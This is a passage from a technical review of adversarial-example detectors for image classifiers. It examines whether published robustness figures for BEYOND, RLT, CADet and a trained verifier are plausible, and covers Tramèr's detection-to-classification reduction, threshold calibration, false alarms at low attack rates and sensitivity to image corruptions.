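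Finding an input that satisfies both tests within a small perturbation budget may be hard, and the results fit this. BEYOND does well at a budget of 0.01, does poorly at 8/255, and fails completely above 16/255, where He et al. report that an attacker can satisfy both tests at once.

With perturbations of up to 16/255, an attacker could defeat either test alone but did less well against both together. This shows that a second test helps, but almost any added requirement would make an attack harder, whether or not it conflicted with the first test.

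The other, more direct evidence comes from the 2022 preprint, in which He and colleagues measured how often the two goals called for conflicting changes to the image. They report rates mostly between 48% and 56%, which tend to fall as the budget grows, and take this as support for their analysis. But if they counted pixel by pixel, as their illustration suggests, two unrelated goals would conflict on about half of the pixels, and directly opposed goals on nearly all of them. The measured rates look more like those of unrelated goals, and an attacker can usually make progress on two unrelated goals at the same time.

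RLT shows a much clearer conflict. Yun and colleagues compared the direction that best fools the classifier with the direction that best lowers the recovery test's score. Across 1,000 attacked images, the median cosine similarity between the two was −0.762 (−1 means exactly opposite), and it was negative for 99.8% of the images. RLT's robust accuracy still fell to little more than 20%. Gradients describe only the effect of a very small step, so goals that conflict at one point may be compatible elsewhere within the allowed perturbation. Even good evidence of a local conflict is therefore a poor substitute for testing the detector against a strong attack.

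### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Claims like these can also be judged without running a new attack. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can construct a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Here a defence counts as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the correct label and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

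1. Run the defence on the input. If the detector accepts the input, use the label.
2. If the detector flags it, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose the defence is robust at 8/255 on a picture of a panda, and an attacker changes the picture by up to 4/255. If the detector flags the changed picture, the search checks every image within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. The defence labels every image it accepts within that distance "panda", so the new classifier outputs "panda".

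The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

Nobody could run the new classifier in practice, because searching every image within 4/255 is infeasible for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at 4/255.

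Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier better than the best one available. The table lists five detectors discussed earlier. Its last column gives the robust accuracy of a leading classifier at half the detector's budget.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Leading classifier at half the budget |
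|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, so Tramèr had to treat their results against fixed attacks as if they were worst-case results. A reader who takes a high detection rate as a sign of security makes the same assumption.

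### Is 94.50% plausible?

Taken literally, BEYOND's 94.50% with an adversarially trained classifier implies that another classifier exists that correctly labels 94.50% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 4/255. The best figure Tramèr knew of, for classifiers trained without extra data, was about 79%. The 94.50% is even higher than the accuracy on clean images of all four adversarially trained classifiers that He and colleagues combined with BEYOND elsewhere, the best of which reached 92.23%.

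The literal reading is probably wrong, though, because Tramèr's definition also counts mistakes and false alarms on clean images as failures. His formula for converting published results adds up all the possible errors:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 100\% - \text{successful attacks} - \text{false alarms} - \text{clean errors}$$

Subtracting 5.5% for successful attacks, 5% for false alarms and 7.8% for clean errors from 100% leaves 81.7%. That is only 2.7 points above 79%, a gap that extra training data could explain. The 94.50% figure therefore can't be taken at face value, though the measurement itself could still be correct.

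BEYOND's own results raise a more serious doubt. When He and colleagues attacked the same kind of combination with AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, robust accuracy was between 81.3% and 84.4%, apparently at the same budget. An attacker who knows the detector can also ignore it, so knowing it should never make an attack less successful. Excluding images that the classifier got wrong before any attack would raise the AutoAttack figures to 92% at most, still below the 94.50% under the adaptive attack. Unless the two tests used different classifiers or thresholds, the adaptive attack failed on some images where AutoAttack succeeded.

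RLT shows a similar jump, from just over 20% to between 93.32% and 93.57%, when Yun and colleagues combine it with an adversarially trained classifier. Some improvement makes sense because fooling such a classifier takes a larger or more carefully chosen change, which leaves the attacker less freedom to evade the detector. But in one of the three settings, RLT seems unable to distinguish the attacks that still succeed from clean images. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% cuts successful attacks only from 6.7% to 3.7%, about what random flagging would achieve.

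### What the reduction leaves open

Tramèr's result does not rule out robust detection. A detector with a surprisingly good score might be a real breakthrough, for classification as well as detection. Unlimited computation might also make classifiers more robust, in which case the classifier that the detector implies would be less surprising.

The factor of two is also useful. If a classifier withstands changes of 4/255 on a given share of images, one could aim to build a detector that matches it at 8/255. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, already roughly fit this pattern. Tramèr cites a certified detector with 37% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a certified classifier with 39% at 4/255.

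The proof requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the area they cover, which does not have this property, so the result does not apply to them. The result also does not limit how well a detector can catch attackers who do not know about it. Applying the result also requires an error rate at a fixed threshold, which neither CADet's AUROC nor U-CAN's F1 scores provide.

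### Training a second network on adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* uses attack images as well as clean data to build its detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to give the correct label to images designed to fool both networks. If the classifier labels an image "bus" but the verifier gives "bus" a probability of only 2%, the detector flags the image. They use clean images to set the threshold for each class, with a target of 5% false alarms.

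To make the training images harder, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also record an "activation signature" for each class. This is a set of up to 256 values inside the classifier that best separate real members of the class from adversarial examples made to imitate it. They then design the training attacks to match the signature of the class being imitated. The finished detector does not use the signatures.

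The next table gives bypass rates when the attacker targets each detector directly. The first two data columns use an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the last uses an L2 budget of 3.0. The four simpler detectors measure the classifier's confidence or how unusual its internal activations are.

| Dataset | Four simpler detectors, PGD | Verifier, PGD | Verifier, C&W-style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0–100% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
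| SVHN | 97.0–98.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 99.7–100% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The simpler detectors have AUROCs between 0.6% and 37%, so they usually score attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The verifier is much better, though attackers using PGD still get past it more than half the time. On CIFAR-10 it stops about 43% of successful attacks, roughly twice RLT's robust accuracy under its strongest attack. The comparison is loose because attackers in the verifier's tests had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

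Two other L∞ attacks gave almost identical bypass rates. One of them finishes with the same kind of detector-aware PGD, so the agreement is not strong evidence that the verifier handles new attacks.

The verifier's robustness comes from training on adaptive attacks, not from its signatures. Removing the signatures lowered the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images. In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive training raised the bypass rate to 99.8%. Adversarial training also helped Moayeri and Feizi's SimCat, raising its robustness to an adaptive L2 attack on ImageNet by 32%, to 71.7%, without lowering its accuracy on clean images. Both methods train on attack data, which CADet and BEYOND were designed to do without.

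Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat the C&W results as a sign that robustness does not carry over well between L∞ and L2 attacks. The size of the budgets may explain much of the pattern. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows considerably larger changes than those used to train the verifier. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, so the same change gives a distance of about 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the images at that size, the L2 budget was smaller than the training budget on STL-10, the only dataset on which the verifier stopped most of the C&W-style attacks.

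## False alarms and the cost of covering more attacks

Many of the detection rates reported for BEYOND and RLT apply when the detector is allowed to flag 5% of clean images. A developer can set this limit without attack data, but the actual rate will only be close to 5%, and only on images like those used for calibration. If a service receives few attacks, even a rate of exactly 5% would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

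### What clean calibration images guarantee

Suppose a developer has 99 clean calibration images that were not used in training and wants a false-positive rate of 5%. The developer scores them, sorts the scores from least to most suspicious and uses the 95th as the threshold. If a new clean image comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among these images. The detector flags it only if it ranks among the five most suspicious, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. Yun and colleagues prove the general version of this rule, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed but requires the developer to fix the scoring method before scoring the calibration images. CADet's p-values work the same way, except that low scores are the suspicious ones.

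The 5% false-alarm limit is an average over all clean images. If half the clean uploads show cats and half show dogs, a detector that flags 1% of the cats and 9% of the dogs meets the limit.

A developer can use clean images to set a detector's false alarm rate, but not to predict what share of attacks it will catch. With thresholds that flag 5% of clean images, BEYOND catches 93.42% of AutoAttack images on CIFAR-10 but only 61.05% of FGSM images on ImageNet.

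### How far the actual rate can be from the target

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With one particular set of n images and a target rate α, the actual rate differs from the target by a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

Guille-Escuret and colleagues calibrate CADet on 2,000 images. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points, so about nine times in ten it will be between 4.2% and 5.8%.

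Much lower targets for the false-alarm rate are harder to meet accurately. At 0.1%, the threshold is the score of the second most suspicious of the 2,000 images, so it depends on just two of them. The actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, which is 70% of the target, and could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.24%. With a target below 0.05%, the detector would never flag anything, because the smallest p-value that 2,000 images can produce is 1/2,001, or about 0.05%.

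Yun and colleagues measured this variation for RLT by calibrating it on random subsets of different sizes, with a target of 5%. The last column gives the standard deviation calculated from the formula.

| Calibration images | Average measured FPR | Measured standard deviation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 2.18 points |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 0.69 points |
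| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 0.44 points |

One in twenty subsets of 100 images led to a false-positive rate above 8.3%. The measured variation for large subsets is probably too low, because the subsets appear to come from the same 5,000 images and therefore overlap. A developer who collects new images should expect variation closer to what the formula predicts.

### When attacks are rare

If a service receives a million images and one in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 49,995 clean images. Only about 0.18% of its alarms are real. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, finding the 90 attacks takes more than 400 hours.

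The next table gives the share of alarms that are real at other rates, assuming that the detector always catches 90% of attacks.

| Attacks among all inputs | 5% FPR | 1% FPR | 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.89% | 8.3% |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. Calibrating for that rate takes at least 11,100 clean images, and with only that many, the threshold would be the highest score among them.

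In practice, the detector also catches fewer attacks as the threshold gets stricter. Yun and colleagues report RLT's results against FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts.

| FPR | Attacked images flagged | Clean images labelled correctly and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% |
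| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% |
| 20% | 99.00% | 76.07% |

(Another of their results for the same attack gives 84.84% at a false-positive rate of 5%, so differences of a couple of points mean little.)

Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% more than triples the number of missed attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the share of alarms that are real attacks rises only from 0.17% to 0.57%.

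Based on these results, using RLT at a 1% false-positive rate improves overall accuracy only if FGSM attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs. Without the detector, the classifier labels 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of FGSM images correctly. With it, the system handles 91.77% of clean images and 71.43% of FGSM images correctly, counting an attacked image as a success if the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, overall accuracy is 92.42% without the detector and 91.75% with it.

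That calculation gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector becomes worthwhile at about one attack in 6,300 inputs. An operator therefore needs some idea of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do to choose a sensible threshold.

Yun and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a threshold, based on a lower bound on overall accuracy. For FGSM, the rule gives a false-positive rate of 10% if the share of attacks is unknown and 1% if attacks make up at most 1% of inputs. The rule requires measured results against an attack, so a developer with only clean images could not apply it.

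### What an additional test costs

A detector can cover more kinds of attack by running several tests and flagging an image if any test gives an unusual result. But each added test can raise the number of false alarms. If two tests each flag 5% of clean images, together they flag 5% if they always flag the same images, 9.75% if they are independent, and 10% if they never flag the same image. Ten independent tests with the same 5% rate would flag about 40%.

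BEYOND flags an input if either of its two tests does, so a developer who sets each test to a 5% false alarm rate could end up with nearly twice as many false alarms as intended.

Keeping the total false-positive rate at 5% while adding tests means making each test stricter, so each one catches fewer attacked images. If the tests never flag the same clean image, two tests can flag 2.5% each, and ten can flag 0.5% each. If a test's scores follow a bell curve and an attack raises the average score by three standard deviations, the test catches 91% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%, 85% at 2.5% and 66% at 0.5%.

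Covering a second attack can be worth the loss in detection. Suppose test A responds only to attack A, and test B only to attack B, each as strongly as in this example. Test A alone catches 91% of attack A but only 5% of attack B, the same rate at which it flags clean images. Running both tests, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate, catches at least 85% of each attack. Adding eight more tests for attacks that nobody uses would reduce both figures to about 66%.

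Lowering the false-positive rate can reduce a real detector's detection rate more than the bell curve predicts. When RLT's false-positive rate drops from 5% to 1%, its detection of FGSM on CIFAR-10 falls from 86.79% to 57.67%. A bell curve that matched the result at 5% would give about 67% at 1%.

RLT squares its two normalised scores and adds them, so that a single test replaces two separate alarms. If the scores are independent, the sum exceeds 5.99 for 5% of clean images. An image with a perfectly typical logit score then triggers an alarm only if its recovery score is more than 2.45 standard deviations from normal. That threshold would be 1.96 for the recovery test alone, and 2.24 for two separate tests with the same total false-positive rate. The combined test works better for images that are moderately unusual on both scores. Two scores of 1.8 give a sum of 6.48, which triggers an alarm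 even though neither score reaches 2.24.

In Yun and colleagues' results, adding the scores helps against FGSM on ImageNet but hurts against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where the recovery test is weak.

### Unfamiliar subjects, blur and new cameras

A detector trained only on clean images learns what those images have in common. It can therefore raise a false alarm on a clean image that differs from them, such as one that shows an unfamiliar object or comes from a different camera.

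CADet has an AUROC of 83.42 on plant photographs from iNaturalist, which means it rates a random plant photograph as more suspicious than a random ImageNet photograph 83% of the time. Guille-Escuret and colleagues count this as a success because they also want to detect new classes, but a detector meant to catch only attacks would ideally score 50.

The AUROC alone does not determine how many plant photographs CADet would flag at a given threshold. If the scores for ImageNet and plant photographs followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the ImageNet photographs would flag about 39% of the plant photographs. If such plant photographs made up a tenth of all uploads, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 8.4%.

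The contrastive encoder also picks up subtle differences between image sets that contain the same classes. CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for CIFAR-10, contains no attacked images. Even so, the two-sample test with this encoder reported a difference between the two test sets in 15.4% of trials with 50 images from each and in 32.5% of trials with 100. The expected rate is 5% when both sets come from the same source. The two sets do differ, but an operator using the test as an attack alarm would have had three to six times as many false alarms as planned.

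Yun and colleagues measured how changes in image quality affect RLT. They set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied it to altered clean images. They then recalculated the threshold using images altered in the same way.

| Change to clean images | FPR with original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
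| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

RLT tolerates the changes in contrast and brightness but flags almost four in five pixelated images. An app update that shrinks and re-enlarges images could cause similar false alarms, which the operator might mistake for a wave of attacks.

Such changes can increase the false-positive rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues added random noise of up to 32/255 to each pixel value. The false-positive rate rose from 5% to 17.51% at one threshold, about 3.5 times the intended rate, and from 1% to 12.38% at a stricter one, about 12 times the intended rate. Noise of up to 8/255 made little difference at either threshold. The test included only images whose label the noise did not change, which probably left out some that the detector would have flagged.

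Recalibration restores the false-positive rate, but the operator has to notice the change and collect clean images from the new source. It may also make the detector miss more attacks. When most pixelated images score above the old threshold, the new threshold has to be much higher, and attacked images that score below it won't trigger an alarm. Yun and colleagues do not report how many attacks RLT still catches after recalibration.

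They did measure this trade-off for a related score, which can't serve as a detector because it requires both the clean original and the altered image. When calibrated only on cropped images, the score flagged 96.1% of attacks, but also 26.6% of flipped images and 22.3% of noisy ones. Calibrating it on a mixture of all three harmless changes lowered each false-positive rate to between 4.3% and 5.6%, but also lowered attack detection to 88.4%. When calibrated on noisy images alone, it detected 79.8% of attacks and flagged 65.6% of cropped images.

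Li and colleagues' transfer tests provide similar evidence for their prototype method. If their "detection rate" for clean images is the share correctly judged clean, the false-positive rate is 100% minus that figure.

| Test images | Training images | PAA-ResNet-L | DINOv2 | DTBA (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.8% |
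| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ILSVRC | 5.8% | 6.6% | 13.2% |

All three methods flag more clean images when the training images come from another dataset. The increase is smallest for PAA-ResNet-L on ImageNet-R and for DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, and largest for the supervised detector on both datasets. Self-supervised training may therefore limit this kind of false alarm, but PAA-ResNet-L's false alarm rate on CIFAR-100 still rises by almost half.

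None of these tests shows how CADet or BEYOND would respond to blur or pixelation. SimCLR's training includes blur and colour changes but not pixelation, so CADet's encoder might tolerate blur and colour changes better than RLT does.

### Which published results can be compared

The five main detectors come with different measures, and some of their papers give no detection rate at a known false-positive rate.

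| Detector | Main measures | Source of the threshold | Lowest FPR with a stated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADet | AUROC | No fixed threshold | None |
| BEYOND | TPR, AUROC, robust accuracy | Clean images | 3% |
| PAA-ResNet | Share of clean and of attacked images judged correctly | Not stated | 2.9% (implied) |
| U-CAN | Best F1 | Attacked images, separately for each test | None |
| RLT | AUROC, TPR, robust accuracy | Clean images | 1%, for FGSM only |

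U-CAN's results are the hardest to compare with the others because Mizrahi and colleagues report only the best F1 for each test. These scores are useful mainly for comparing U-CAN with the other detectors in the same paper.

On ImageNet-R, PAA-ResNet-L caught 86.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. These results look similar to BEYOND's at a false-positive rate of 5%, but PAA-ResNet-L's detection rate is an average over seven attacks, some with much smaller budgets.

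AUROC is the best metric for comparing CADet, BEYOND and RLT. All three papers include ImageNet tests with the same budgets for FGSM (0.05, about 13/255) and PGD (0.02, about 5/255). The classifier under attack was a ResNet-50 in CADet's tests and a DenseNet-121 in the other two papers' tests.

| Attack | CADet | BEYOND | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.56 | 97.59 | 97.60 |
| PGD | 94.88 | 96.26 | 99.99 |

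The FGSM results are practically identical. RLT's lead on PGD is large enough to matter, even allowing for the different classifiers and attacked images. The C&W results are less comparable because the papers use different settings.

Equal AUROCs do not mean that the detectors would perform equally well in use. For an AUROC A and a false-positive rate f, both written as fractions, the true-positive rate must be at least

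$$1 - \frac{1-A}{f}$$

With an AUROC of 97.6, the formula gives a minimum detection rate of 52% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 100%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a negative number, so the AUROC doesn't guarantee any detections. Two detectors with the same AUROC on FGSM could therefore differ greatly at the low false-positive rates that a service with few attacks would need.
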